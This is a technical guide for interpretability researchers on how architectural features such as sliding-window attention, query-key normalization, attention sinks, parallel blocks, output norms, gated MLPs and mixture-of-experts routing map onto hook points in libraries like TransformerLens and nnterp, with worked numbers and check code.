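| Mistral 7B, later versions | None | All global |
| Gemma 2 | 4,096 | Local, global, local, global, … |
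| Gemma 3 1B | 512 | Five local, one global, repeated |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 128 | Local, global, local, global, … |

The global layers of the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B are 5, 11, 17 and 23, counting from zero. The other 22 are local. Hugging Face's *GptOss* documents a similar list in that model's config, `layer_types`, and a loader can translate it in one line:

```python
attn_types = ["local" if t == "sliding_attention" else "global"
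              for t in hf_config.layer_types]
```

Reading this list is safer than writing the pattern by hand. If a developer mistakenly started Gemma 2 with a global layer, the model would still have the right number of each layer type and would produce the right logits for every prompt of up to 4,096 tokens.

(The notes in HookedTransformer's attention code still say that only GPT-Neo uses local attention. The same file chooses a rotary base for Gemma 3's local layers, so the notes are out of date.)

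The window also affects how attention patterns should be interpreted. In a local layer of gpt-oss, every weight beyond a distance of 127 tokens is zero by construction, so these zeros are not evidence of which tokens the head favors. A head that copies from an earlier occurrence of the current token can reach beyond that distance only in a global layer. Information can still travel further than the window over several layers, because each local layer can move it another 127 tokens.

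### Query-key normalization

Some models apply RMSNorm to the queries and keys, which limits how large the scores can get. Without the learned scale, a normalized vector with $d_{head}$ coordinates has length $\sqrt{d_{head}}$. The dot product of two such vectors is at most $d_{head}$, so after division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ the score is at most $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, or 16 for a head of width 256. The learned scales can raise or lower this limit.

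Models differ in how many coordinates they normalize together. Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Apertus, an open Swiss model, normalize each head separately. OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and OLMoE normalize the whole projected vector before splitting it into heads. Suppose a layer has two heads of width 2, with queries $(3, 3)$ and $(1, 1)$:

| Normalization | Query of head 0 | Query of head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Per head | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
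| Whole vector | (1.34, 1.34) | (0.45, 0.45) |

Normalizing the whole query vector at once leaves head 0's query three times as long as head 1's, so head 0's attention is likely to be sharper. Normalizing each head separately removes this difference in length.

The learned scales have different shapes as well. For per-head normalization, HookedTransformer creates `d_head` scales for the queries and another `d_head` for the keys, and all heads share them. For the OLMo models, it creates one scale for every coordinate of every head. The code identifies these models by their Hugging Face class name, not by a config option, so adding a new model with the same kind of normalization would require changing the code.

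#### Hook points and normalization

In HookedTransformer, `hook_q` and `hook_k` run on the vectors before either kind of normalization, while `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k` run on them after normalization and rotation. Keys in the generation cache are already normalized.

The normalization can undo or spread an intervention at `hook_q`. Doubling a head's query there has no effect in Qwen3, because the norm divides by the new size. In OLMo 2, an edit to one head changes the others. In the example above, setting the query of head 1 to zero lowers the root mean square of the whole vector from 2.24 to 2.12, so the query of head 0 grows from (1.34, 1.34) to (1.41, 1.41) and all its scores rise by about 5%. The effect of a single edit is usually smaller with more heads. Editing at `hook_rot_q` avoids both problems.

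Whole-vector normalization also conflicts with the ungrouping option from the previous section. In an OLMo model with grouped-query attention, the norm has one scale for each stored key coordinate. Ungrouping the heads produces several times as many key coordinates, so the code implies that the forward pass should fail with a shape error, though this has not been tested.

The weights tell less about the scores than they do in Llama. With normalization per head and no biases, the score is

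$$S_{ij} = \frac{u_i\,W_Q\,\Gamma_Q\,R_{i-j}\,\Gamma_K\,W_K^\top\,u_j^\top}{\mathrm{rms}(q_i)\,\mathrm{rms}(k_j)\,\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

where $\Gamma_Q$ and $\Gamma_K$ are diagonal matrices of the learned scales. The library's `attn.QK` property leaves both of them out, so one has to multiply them in. The numerator then gives the sign of the score. It doesn't reliably give the order of the keys, because $\mathrm{rms}(k_j)$ is different for each token.

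TransformerBridge has much the same arrangement for rotary models. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.position_embeddings_attention module*, its attention component recomputes the layer step by step, including query-key norms, sliding windows and softcapping. `hook_q` comes after the projection and `hook_rot_q` after the rotation.

### Attention sinks

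A softmax always gives weights that sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. MIT HAN Lab, a research group on efficient AI, found that language models put large amounts of unused attention on the first few tokens, which it calls attention sinks. Dropping these tokens from the cache to save memory made the models produce gibberish. Keeping the first four tokens in the cache permanently, along with a sliding window of recent ones, fixed this.

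gpt-oss has a sink built in. Each head $h$ has a learned number $b_h$, which the model treats as one more score in the softmax:

$$A^h_{ij} = \frac{e^{S^h_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{j'} e^{S^h_{ij'}}}$$

The sinks have no value vectors, although Hugging Face describes them as auxiliary tokens. The model computes the softmax with the sink score as an extra column and then drops that column, so the remaining weights sum to less than one. With the three visible scores from the window example (0, 1 and 2) and a sink score of 2, the remaining weights are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40, and the dropped column held the other 0.40.

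The head's output is therefore 0.60 times what it would be without the sink. This scaling lets a head write almost nothing to the residual stream when no token is relevant, so researchers should not rescale the rows to sum to one before computing the head's contribution. In gpt-oss, the share of attention that a head leaves unused is one minus the row sum. In other models, researchers have to estimate this share from the weight on the first token.

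#### Support for sinks in the libraries

HookedTransformer's code has no place for the extra term, because its softmax runs over the token scores alone.

TransformerBridge has an option for such models, `maintain_native_attention`, which keeps Hugging Face's own attention code instead of replacing it. Attention sinks are one reason to use it, according to TransformerLens. With this option, pre-softmax scores are hard to access because Hugging Face's attention modules return only the weights after the softmax.

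The documentation for the bridge's gpt-oss adapter mentions how it sets up the rotary embedding but does not say how it treats sinks. The description of the component that recomputes rotary attention doesn't mention them either. Anyone who studies attention in gpt-oss should check that the rows sum to less than one:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
print(cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"].sum(-1))
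```

If the attention weights sum to exactly one, the pattern leaves out the sink. Comparing the logits with Hugging Face's would show whether the model's output also leaves it out.

nnterp runs gpt-oss with Hugging Face's code, so the sinks work as OpenAI intended. But Dumas lists support for this model's attention patterns as work in progress. Sinks may be part of the difficulty, since nnterp checks on loading that attention rows sum to one.

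### Eager attention

Fast attention kernels such as FlashAttention avoid storing the attention pattern by processing the keys in blocks. For each query, the kernel keeps the largest score so far, a running sum of exponentials and a running weighted sum of values. After each block, it updates these and discards the block's scores. At the end, it divides the weighted sum by the sum of exponentials to get $z$.

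Eager attention computes the whole score matrix, then the whole pattern, and then multiplies the pattern by the values. Each result is an ordinary PyTorch tensor that a library can return or replace, so TransformerBridge loads models with eager attention by default.

Sinks show how the choice of kernel can constrain a model even outside interpretability. Hugging Face does not support SDPA for gpt-oss, because the sink has to enter the softmax together with all the other scores. It recommends FlashAttention or FlexAttention instead. FlexAttention's `score_mod` can't add a sink, as it sees one score at a time, but the kernel can also return the log of the sum of exponentials for each row, $L_i$. Hugging Face uses this to correct the output afterwards, which amounts to multiplying it by

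$$\frac{e^{L_i}}{e^{L_i} + e^{b_h}}$$

For scores of 0, 1 and 2, $L_i$ is 2.41, and a sink of 2 gives the same factor of 0.60 as before. The output is correct, but there is still no attention pattern to read.

The main cost of eager attention is the memory for the patterns. TransformerBridge loads models in 32-bit precision by default, according to TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, a guide for coding agents that work on the library, and this doubles the cost compared with half precision. For Llama 3 8B, the patterns then take up:

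| Prompt length | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 34 MB | 1.1 GB |
| 8,192 tokens | 8.6 GB | 275 GB |

The last column applies when `run_with_cache` saves every layer's attention pattern. A researcher who needs only two layers can avoid most of this memory use by limiting the cache to chosen hook points with the `names_filter` argument. The forward pass must still hold at least one layer's pattern and a score matrix of the same size in memory at a time.

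Local layers waste much of this memory. The guide *long context gpt oss training*, from the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, notes that gpt-oss alternates between windowed and full attention. With 8,192 tokens and a window of 128, only 1.6% of the entries in a windowed layer's pattern can be nonzero, but eager attention stores every entry. A kernel that supports sliding windows can skip those outside the window.

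Eager attention also rounds differently from SDPA. Someone who compares a bridge with the original model should load the original with the same attention code and precision:

```python
hf_model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "google/gemma-2-2b", attn_implementation="eager", dtype=torch.float32
)
```

For Gemma 2, this also restores the attention cap that SDPA leaves out.

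## Mapping parallel attention and different norm placements

Models also differ in how they connect the attention layer, the MLP and the norms within a block. These differences rarely change a tensor's shape, so a library can get them wrong without raising an error. Even when the mapping is correct, the same hook name may refer to different quantities in different models.

### Two ways to wire a block

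Sequential blocks like GPT-2's and parallel blocks both compute $a = \mathrm{Attn}(N_1(x))$ and $x_{post} = x + a + m$, where $N_1$ is the norm before attention. They differ only in what the MLP reads. With $N_2$ for the norm before the MLP,

$$m = \mathrm{MLP}(N_2(x + a)) \ \text{ (sequential)}, \qquad m = \mathrm{MLP}(N_2(x)) \ \text{ (parallel)}$$

In a parallel block, neither layer has to wait for the other, so the hardware can work on both at once.

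GPT-J has a single norm, so $N_1 = N_2$, and a loader can fit it into the two-norm form by copying the norm's weights into both places. GPT-NeoX has two norms. Both take the same input $x$, so they compute the same mean and variance and differ only in their learned scales and shifts.

Duplicating the shared norm matters for interventions. Editing the output of GPT-J's shared norm changes the input to both attention and the MLP. In a reimplementation with two copies of the norm, the same edit at `ln1` changes only the input to attention.

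HookedTransformer uses the parallel wiring when `parallel_attn_mlp` is on. TransformerBridge uses Hugging Face's code for the wiring and marks parallel blocks with a separate class, `ParallelBlockBridge`. TransformerLens lists GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Phi, Cohere, CodeGen and some Falcon variants as parallel. Like GPT-J, Cohere and CodeGen have one norm shared by attention and the MLP.

The weights of a GPT-NeoX model don't show whether attention and the MLP run in parallel or in sequence, because both arrangements use two norms per block. If a developer forgot to set the option that specifies the arrangement, the model would load normally but return wrong logits.

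Falcon's Hugging Face code adds the attention output to the MLP output in place, overwriting the tensor that holds $m$. According to TransformerLens, this interferes with backward hooks on the MLP output, so the bridge uses an ordinary addition instead. If a plain PyTorch hook on the original model saves $m$ without cloning it immediately, the saved tensor will contain $a + m$ by the end of the block.

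### Paths in a two-layer model

Take a model with two blocks, numbered 0 and 1. The table shows which later components read each component's output directly from the stream:

| Component | Readers in a sequential model | Readers in a parallel model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 0 | MLP 0, attention 1, MLP 1, logits | Attention 1, MLP 1, logits |
| MLP 0 | Attention 1, MLP 1, logits | Attention 1, MLP 1, logits |
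| Attention 1 | MLP 1, logits | Logits |
| MLP 1 | Logits | Logits |

In the sequential model, a path from the embedding to the logits can pass through or skip each of the four components, which gives $2^4 = 16$ paths. In the parallel model, a path can pass through attention, the MLP or neither in each block, but not both, which gives $3^2 = 9$. With 12 blocks, as in GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, the counts are about 16.8 million for the sequential model and 531,000 for the parallel one.

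A small example shows the effect on an experiment. Suppose the stream has one coordinate, there are no norms, attention returns $2x$ and the MLP returns $\max(0, \text{input} - 2)$. With $x = 1$:

| Wiring | $a$ | $m$ | $x_{post}$ | $x_{post}$ with attention silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Parallel | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Removing attention lowers the sequential block's output by 3, of which 2 is attention's own output and 1 is the resulting change in the MLP's output. In the parallel block, removing attention lowers the output by exactly $a$, attention's own output.

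Parallel attention restricts the circuits researchers can expect to find. In GPT-2, a head in block 0 could fetch the previous token, and the MLP in the same block could respond to the pair of tokens. In Pythia, the MLP in block 1 is the first that could respond to the pair. Pythia also adds no position vector to the stream, so the output of its first MLP depends only on the current token. One could compute that output for every token in the vocabulary without running any prompts.

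Path-patching code may include an edge from layer 5's attention to layer 5's MLP. In a parallel model, this edge has no effect. If the code computes the MLP's input by adding the attention output $a$ to the layer input $x$, it will report an effect that does not exist in the model.

The following test shows which wiring a model has:

```python
prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
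saved = {}

def silence(a, hook):
    return torch.zeros_like(a)

def save(m, hook):
    saved["m"] = m.clone()

model.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=[
    ("blocks.5.attn.hook_out", silence),
    ("blocks.5.mlp.hook_out", save),
])
print((saved["m"] - cache["blocks.5.mlp.hook_out"]).abs().max())
```

The difference should be zero for Pythia and clearly above zero for GPT-2.

### The missing middle state

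Both TransformerLens classes leave out `hook_resid_mid` for parallel models, which never compute $x + a$. The bridge's structure guide, as the first section explains, wrongly treats this name as a second old name for `attn.hook_out`. In the code, the two old names lead to different places:

| Old name | Sequential block | Parallel block |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_attn_out` | `attn.hook_out`, which gives $a$ | `attn.hook_out`, which gives $a$ |
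| `hook_resid_mid` | `ln2.hook_in`, which gives $x + a$ | Absent |

A researcher who followed the guide could invalidate a patching experiment by writing a stored value of $x + a$ to `attn.hook_out`. The block would add the residual stream $x$ again, so the MLP would read $2x + a$.

The new name, `ln2.hook_in`, can exist in a GPT-NeoX model because the architecture has a second norm, but that norm takes the block's input $x$. Code that uses `ln2.hook_in` for the stream after attention would get $x$ instead, without any error.

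Some of the library's analysis functions also rely on a middle state. The cache that `run_with_cache` returns has a method, `accumulated_resid`, that stacks the stream at successive layers and reads `hook_resid_mid` when `incl_mid=True` or `mlp_input=True` (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026). With a parallel model, this should fail with a missing-key error.

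The related method `decompose_resid` is less safe because it doesn't check whether the model runs attention and the MLP in parallel. It splits the stream into the outputs of earlier layers, and `mlp_input=True` adds the current layer's attention output. In a parallel model, this decomposes $x + a$, which no component takes as input. Leaving `mlp_input` at its default gives the right answer, since the MLP takes the same stream as attention.

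### Norms before and after a layer

Some models normalize a layer's output as well as its input, or instead of it. Writing $N'$ for a norm on the output, attention's step is

| Placement | Stream after attention | Vector added to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Before (GPT-2, Llama) | $x + \mathrm{Attn}(N(x))$ | The attention module's output |
| Before and after (Gemma 2) | $x + N'(\mathrm{Attn}(N(x)))$ | The output of $N'$ |
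| After only (OLMo 2) | $x + N'(\mathrm{Attn}(x))$ | The output of $N'$ |

The MLP's step has the same form. In Google's Gemma library, *gm.nn.Block* has a separate switch for each output norm, `use_post_attn_norm` and `use_post_ffw_norm`, so the code also allows a block with only one of them.

Hugging Face module names don't reliably indicate where a norm is placed. In Llama, `post_attention_layernorm` is applied to the residual stream after attention and before the MLP, so it maps to `ln2`. In Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, the module with this name normalizes the attention output, so mapping it to `ln2` would be wrong.

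#### Which hook gives the added vector

On the bridge, `attn.hook_out` gives the attention module's output. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 apply $N'$ to this vector before adding it to the stream. The old name `hook_attn_out` points to the same place by default, but an adapter can redirect it, so the two names can return different vectors in the same model. The example in TransformerLens's documentation redirects it to `ln1_post.hook_out`, the output of a norm after attention, which is the right target for a model like Gemma 2.

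`decompose_resid` stacks `hook_attn_out` and `hook_mlp_out` for every layer, and according to its documentation, the stack sums to the residual stream. For Gemma 2, this is true only if both hook points come after the output norms.

In OLMo 2, `mlp.hook_in` is the safe target for `hook_resid_mid`, because the MLP takes the residual stream as input directly, with no norm before it. The default target, `ln2.hook_in`, gives the middle state only if `ln2` is a norm before the MLP. If an adapter named the norm after the MLP `ln2` and kept the default alias, `hook_resid_mid` would return the MLP's raw output.

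(HookedTransformer also turns off two kinds of weight processing for OLMo 2, folding norm weights and centring the weights that write to the stream, because both assume a norm before each layer, as TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* shows.)

Rather than rely on names, one can test whether the cached vectors add up:

```python
x = cache["blocks.5.hook_in"]
a = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_out"]
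m = cache["blocks.5.mlp.hook_out"]
print((cache["blocks.5.hook_out"] - (x + a + m)).abs().max())
```

For GPT-2, Llama and Pythia, the result should be no larger than rounding error, since the sum holds for both sequential and parallel blocks. For Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, it should be large unless `a` and `m` are the norms' outputs. nnterp's `attentions_output` and `mlps_output` need the same test because they also read the modules' own outputs.

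The test also catches changes unrelated to norms. IBM's Granite models multiply each layer's output by a constant before adding it to the residual stream. TransformerLens lets Hugging Face's forward pass apply Granite's multipliers, so the bridge's hook on the attention output should give the vector before the multiplication.

Bloom has a norm directly after the token embedding, so its residual stream starts at `embed_ln.hook_out`, not `embed.hook_out`. According to TransformerLens, the old name `hook_embed` points to `embed_ln.hook_out` when that hook exists.

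### Errors in direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component's output contributes to a token's logit. The final stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added. If one holds the final norm's scale fixed, the logit splits into the same sum. For a model with RMSNorm, a component that added the vector $c$ contributes

$$\frac{c \odot \gamma}{\mathrm{rms}(x_{final})} \cdot W_U[:, t]$$

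to the logit of token $t$, where $\gamma$ is the final norm's learned scale. Parallel wiring doesn't affect this calculation, because the layers' outputs still add up to the final stream.

Output norms do affect it if $c$ is the raw output. The vector that Gemma 2 actually adds is

$$N'(a) = \frac{a \odot \gamma'}{\mathrm{rms}(a)}$$

so the raw output has the wrong size and usually the wrong direction. Suppose all the learned scales are 1, and attention in one layer has a raw output with a root mean square of 10, while in another layer it is 0.1. The model adds vectors of equal size, but an attribution from the raw outputs would make the first look a hundred times as large.

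The learned scale can even change the sign of a contribution to the token's logit. Suppose $a = (3, 1)$, $\gamma' = (0.5, 2)$, and the contribution is the first coordinate minus the second. The raw output appears to contribute $3 - 1 = 2$. But the model divides $a$ by its root mean square, 2.24, and scales the result by $\gamma'$, so it adds $(0.67, 0.89)$ and the true contribution is $-0.22$.

#### Heads and neurons

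Splitting attention into heads brings the problem back even when `hook_attn_out` is in the right place, because `stack_head_results` doesn't apply an output norm. It computes $z^hW_O^h$ for each head, and these vectors sum to the raw attention output (apart from the bias). `stack_neuron_results` does the same for MLP neurons with their activations and $W_{out}$, also without an output norm.

With `incl_remainder=True`, both methods add a last term equal to the stream minus the sum of the other terms in the stack. The stack then always sums to the stream, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

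To correct a head's contribution in Gemma 2, one can apply the norm with the scale of the whole attention output:

$$c^h = \frac{(z^hW_O^h) \odot \gamma'}{\mathrm{rms}(a)}$$

These vectors do sum to $N'(a)$. Normalizing each head's vector by its own root mean square would be wrong, because it would give all heads roughly the same size. (Passing a vector of ones through the norm returns $\gamma'$, however the model stores it.)

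The split holds only while $\mathrm{rms}(a)$ stays fixed. Ablating a head changes $\mathrm{rms}(a)$, so the norm rescales the outputs of all the other heads. The change in the logit will then differ from the head's direct contribution, even if the outputs of later layers stay the same.

#### Other sources of wrong totals

Norm placement also affects attribution to a middle layer. To apply that layer's norm, the cache's methods divide by the scale stored at `ln1.hook_scale`. In GPT-2, this is the scale of the residual stream that attention reads. If `ln1` is the norm after attention, as it could be in OLMo 2, `ln1.hook_scale` holds the scale of the attention output, so the methods would divide by the wrong number. Attribution to the final logits avoids this problem because it uses `ln_final`.

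Cohere multiplies its logits by a constant, 1/16 by default. TransformerLens folds this factor into the unembedding matrix only when it processes the weights, which the bridge does not do by default. On an unprocessed Cohere model, contributions computed from $W_U$ would sum to 16 times the model's logit, though their ranking would still be correct.

BERT, Google's older encoder model, is a harder case. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components* describes its norms as coming after attention and the MLP, which also fits OLMo 2, but BERT normalizes the stream itself:

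$$x_{mid} = \mathrm{LN}(x + a)$$

The model adds $a$ to the stream here but then rescales the sum, and every later norm rescales it again. A contribution from block 0 has to pass through all of these norms before it is comparable with one from the last block. TransformerLens has a separate block class for BERT, and HookedTransformer's loader does not accept BERT models and directs users to the `HookedEncoder` class instead.

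## Mapping gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts layers

GPT-2's MLP produces one vector of hidden activations per token. Each position in that vector is a neuron, and position 17 is the same neuron for every token. A gated MLP keeps this arrangement but computes each neuron's activation from two projections of the input. In a mixture of experts (MoE), each expert has its own neuron 17, and most experts do not run on a given token.

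### Gated MLPs

With $u$ for the normalized input, a gated MLP computes

$$m = \big(f(uW_{gate}) \odot uW_{in}\big)\,W_{out}$$

Llama's $f$ is Swish, also called SiLU: $f(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid. Gemma uses a version of GELU. Hugging Face's Llama code calls the three matrices `gate_proj`, `up_proj` and `down_proj` and stores each one transposed. In the standard form of Llama 3 8B, $W_{gate}$ and $W_{in}$ have shape [4096, 14336] and $W_{out}$ has shape [14336, 4096].

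There are three places to read a neuron, listed in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp module*. All three tensors have shape [batch, pos, d_mlp], and all the names start with `blocks.0.mlp.` in the first block:

| Activation | Old name | New name | Place in Hugging Face's Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before the activation function, $uW_{gate}$ | `hook_pre` | `gate.hook_out` | Output of `gate_proj` |
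| Linear branch, $uW_{in}$ | `hook_pre_linear` | `in.hook_out` | Output of `up_proj` |
| Product of the two branches | `hook_post` | `out.hook_in` | Input of `down_proj` |

The new names don't always refer to the same value in different models. GPT-2 has no gate, so its `in.hook_out` is the input to the activation function. In Llama, `in.hook_out` never passes through the activation function. Code that assumes `in.hook_out` is the neuron's value before the activation function works on GPT-2 but reads the wrong branch on Llama.

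The old name `hook_pre` avoids this for Llama, but perhaps not for Qwen2 and Qwen3. According to TransformerLens, the Qwen adapters use the general `MLPBridge` class with a gate added. If that class points `hook_pre` to `in.hook_out`, as GPT-2 requires, the old name returns the linear branch in Qwen. Using `gate.hook_out` is safer.

According to the TransformerLens documentation, these inner hook points fire on the bridge only in compatibility mode with processed weights. Otherwise the bridge calls Hugging Face's MLP as a single unit, and only the hooks on its input and output fire. A user who calls `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)` to keep the original weights would therefore get the old names but no neuron activations. HookedTransformer does not have this restriction. In nnterp, the product is available as `model.layers[5].mlp.down_proj.input` for any model that uses Llama's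 module names.

With processed weights, the bridge computes the MLP itself, so it has to find the right activation function. It looks in the model's config for `activation_function`, `hidden_activation`, `hidden_act` and `act_fn`, in that order. The choice matters. At an input of 2, Swish gives 1.76 and GELU gives 1.95. The following lines check both the function and the names of the two branches in a Llama model:

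```python
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
_, cache = model.run_with_cache("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of")
gate = cache["blocks.5.mlp.gate.hook_out"]
linear = cache["blocks.5.mlp.in.hook_out"]
post = cache["blocks.5.mlp.out.hook_in"]
print((post - F.silu(gate) * linear).abs().max())
```

The result should be no larger than rounding error. This check only tests whether the bridge's MLP is consistent with Swish, so a comparison with the original model's output is still necessary.

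#### One neuron in numbers

Suppose a neuron's gate input is 2 and its linear branch is −1.5. Swish turns the 2 into 1.76, so the gate is open, and the neuron's activation is 1.76 × (−1.5) = −2.64. Here are all four combinations of signs:

| Gate input | Linear branch | Gate after Swish | Neuron activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −0.24 | −0.36 |
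| −2 | −1.5 | −0.24 | 0.36 |

GPT-2's neuron activations never go below about −0.17, the minimum of GELU, so each neuron mostly adds a positive multiple of its row of $W_{out}$ to the residual stream. A gated neuron can add or subtract its row, so a researcher who looks only at the texts with the highest activations would miss the cases where it subtracts.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation is also arbitrary. Multiplying the neuron's column of $W_{in}$ by any nonzero number $c$ and its row of $W_{out}$ by $1/c$ multiplies its activations by $c$ but leaves the model's output unchanged. Setting $c = -1$ flips the sign of every activation. Activation sizes can therefore be compared between gated neurons only after multiplying each by the length of that neuron's row of $W_{out}$.

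Patching one branch alone can also produce an activation unlike that of either prompt. If prompt A is the second row of the table and prompt B is the third, the neuron's activation is negative in both. Copying only the gate input from A into B changes the activation to 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.64. This is a valid test of the gate, but its result may depend on a combination of values that never occurs on real text. Patching the product avoids this problem for a single neuron.

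### Fused gate-and-up matrices

Microsoft's Phi-3 stores $W_{gate}$ and $W_{in}$ as one matrix, `gate_up_proj`. In Phi-3-mini, the stream has 3,072 coordinates and the MLP has 8,192 neurons, so the fused matrix is 16,384 × 3,072 in Hugging Face's layout. Its first half is the gate. A reimplementation can split it once, on loading:

```python
W = hf_model.model.layers[0].mlp.gate_up_proj.weight     # [16384, 3072]
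W_gate, W_in = W.T.split(8192, dim=1)                    # two [3072, 8192] matrices
```

After this, the forward pass is the same as Llama's. candle-mi, a Rust interpretability library, instead treats a fused gate as a separate MLP layout and splits the fused projection's output.

This is harder for a wrapper, because Hugging Face's forward pass multiplies by the whole matrix and never calls a separate gate module. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.joint_gate_up_mlp module*, the bridge splits the matrix into two linear components and rebuilds the MLP's forward pass around them. Phi-3 then has the same three hook points as Llama. An adapter can supply its own splitting function for models with a different layout.

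The two halves have the same shape, so swapping them raises no error. The neuron with a gate input of 2 and a linear branch of −1.5 would then compute Swish(−1.5) × 2 = −0.55 instead of −2.64.

OpenAI's gpt-oss needs a different split because its gate and linear columns alternate, with the gate at columns 0, 2, 4 and so on. Cutting the matrix in the middle would put both kinds of column in each branch. The model also clips both branches and adds 1 to the linear one before multiplying them. As a result, a neuron whose linear branch is zero outputs zero in Llama, but in gpt-oss it outputs its gate activation.

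In nnterp, a researcher has to separate the gate input from the linear branch by hand. For neuron 17 of Phi-3-mini, the gate input is column 17 of `gate_up_proj.output`, and the linear branch is column 8,209.

### Routing

An MoE model has far more parameters than it uses for any one token. The model gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 21 billion parameters but uses about 3.6 billion per token, according to *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers*. In each layer, it picks 4 of 32 experts. The calculation for one token, with $N$ experts of which the router picks $k$, goes as follows:

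1. The router multiplies the token's vector $u$ by a matrix of shape [d_model, $N$]. This gives one router logit per expert.
2. A softmax over all $N$ logits, or a sigmoid on each one, turns the logits into scores.
3. The router picks the $k$ experts with the highest scores.
4. The chosen scores become the weights $g_i$. Some models first rescale them to sum to one.
5. Each chosen expert, usually a gated MLP, computes its output $E_i(u)$.
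6. The layer returns $\sum_i g_iE_i(u)$. If it has shared experts, which run on every token, it adds their outputs as well.

Mixtral (from the company Mistral AI), OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 differ at almost every step:

| | Mixtral 8x7B | OLMoE-1B-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 8 | 64 | 256 |
| Picked for each token | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Scores | Softmax | Softmax | Sigmoid |
| Weights rescaled to sum to one | Yes | No | Yes, then multiplied by 2.5 |
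| Shared experts | None | None | 1 |
| Layers with an ordinary gated MLP | None | None | The first 3 |

To see the difference, take a small layer with four experts, router logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$. All three rules pick experts 0 and 1, leaving aside two features of DeepSeek-V3 that affect the choice:

| Rule | Scores of experts 0 and 1 | Weights of experts 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.644, 0.237 | 0.731, 0.269 |
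| OLMoE | 0.644, 0.237 | 0.644, 0.237 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.881, 0.731 | 1.366, 1.134 |

Mixtral's rule gives the same weights as a softmax over the two chosen logits alone, because the rescaling cancels the other experts' share of the sum:

$$\frac{e^{s_i}/\sum_{\text{all}} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{\text{chosen}} e^{s_l}/\sum_{\text{all}} e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{\text{chosen}} e^{s_l}}$$

A developer can implement either version, but there is no such choice for OLMoE, whose two weights add up to 0.881. Mistakenly rescaling them to add up to 1 would make this layer's output 13.5% too large, even though the chosen experts and tensor shapes would still be correct. If an intervention raises the logit of an unchosen expert without getting it picked, Mixtral's output stays the same, but the weights of OLMoE's chosen experts all shrink.

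#### Choosing with one number and weighting with another

DeepSeek-V3 adds a learned bias to each expert's score when it picks experts, but not when it computes the weights. The bias keeps the experts about equally busy. During training, it rises for experts that receive too few tokens and falls for those that receive too many. (MaxText, a library for training language models, has code for the same update and credits DeepSeek-V3.)

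In the small example, expert 2 has a score of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Adding a bias of 0.3 raises this to 0.8, so expert 2 displaces expert 1, whose score is 0.731. The layer still computes expert 2's weight from its original score of 0.5, so experts 0 and 2 get weights of 1.595 and 0.905. Sorting the router's logits would therefore give the wrong list of active experts.

The model also divides its 256 experts into 8 groups, scores each group by its top two biased expert scores, and selects experts only from the 4 highest-scoring groups. An expert can therefore be excluded because the others in its group scored badly.

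Recent models mostly recombine these options. According to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Recursive's Flint, added to the Transformers library in October 2026, picks 6 of 256 experts by sigmoid score, adds a shared expert at full strength, and has ordinary MLPs in its first two layers. Mistral Large 4, added three days later, picks 4 of 128 experts and also has one shared expert.

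### Hook points on the router

HookedTransformer computes the routing in its own code and has hook points for the expert weights (`hook_expert_weights`) and the indices of the chosen experts (`hook_expert_indices`). A researcher can use these to see which experts processed a token and how much weight each one received. The last axis of the weights has length $N$ if the hook comes before the top-k choice and $k$ if it comes after, so it helps to print their shape before indexing them.

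TransformerBridge uses the class `MoEBridge` for mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers and leaves the whole calculation to Hugging Face. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.moe module*, some Hugging Face MoE layers return their output and router scores as a pair, and the bridge passes the scores through a hook point. If a layer returns only its output, this hook captures nothing.

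An `MoEBridge` still has the old neuron names, but `hook_pre` is now an alias for the layer's input and `hook_post` for its output. In Mixtral, both therefore have 4,096 coordinates per token, none of which are neurons. Code that collects the most active neurons from `hook_post` would run on Mixtral but return coordinates of the residual stream instead.

#### What a single `d_mlp` axis cannot express

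TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* gives the model-wide `W_in` the shape [n_layers, d_model, d_mlp]. Mixtral would also need an axis for experts.

The activations are harder to fit. If they were stored as [batch, pos, $k$, d_mlp], with an axis for the $k$ chosen experts, slot 0 could contain expert 5's neurons for one token and expert 2's for the next. Averaging slot 0 over tokens would then mix unrelated neurons. An axis for all $N$ experts keeps each neuron in its own place, but most of the stored entries are empty. DeepSeek-V3's experts have 2,048 neurons each, so one layer would need 256 × 2,048 = 524,288 entries per token, 97% of them empty.

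These entries are empty because the router skipped the expert, so the model never computed the expert's activations for that token. A zero in GPT-2, by contrast, is a computed activation. A neuron's mean over all tokens can therefore be very different from its mean over the tokens routed to its expert.

MLP width can change from layer to layer. In DeepSeek-V3, only the first three layers have ordinary MLPs with 18,432 neurons, so no single value of `d_mlp` describes the model.

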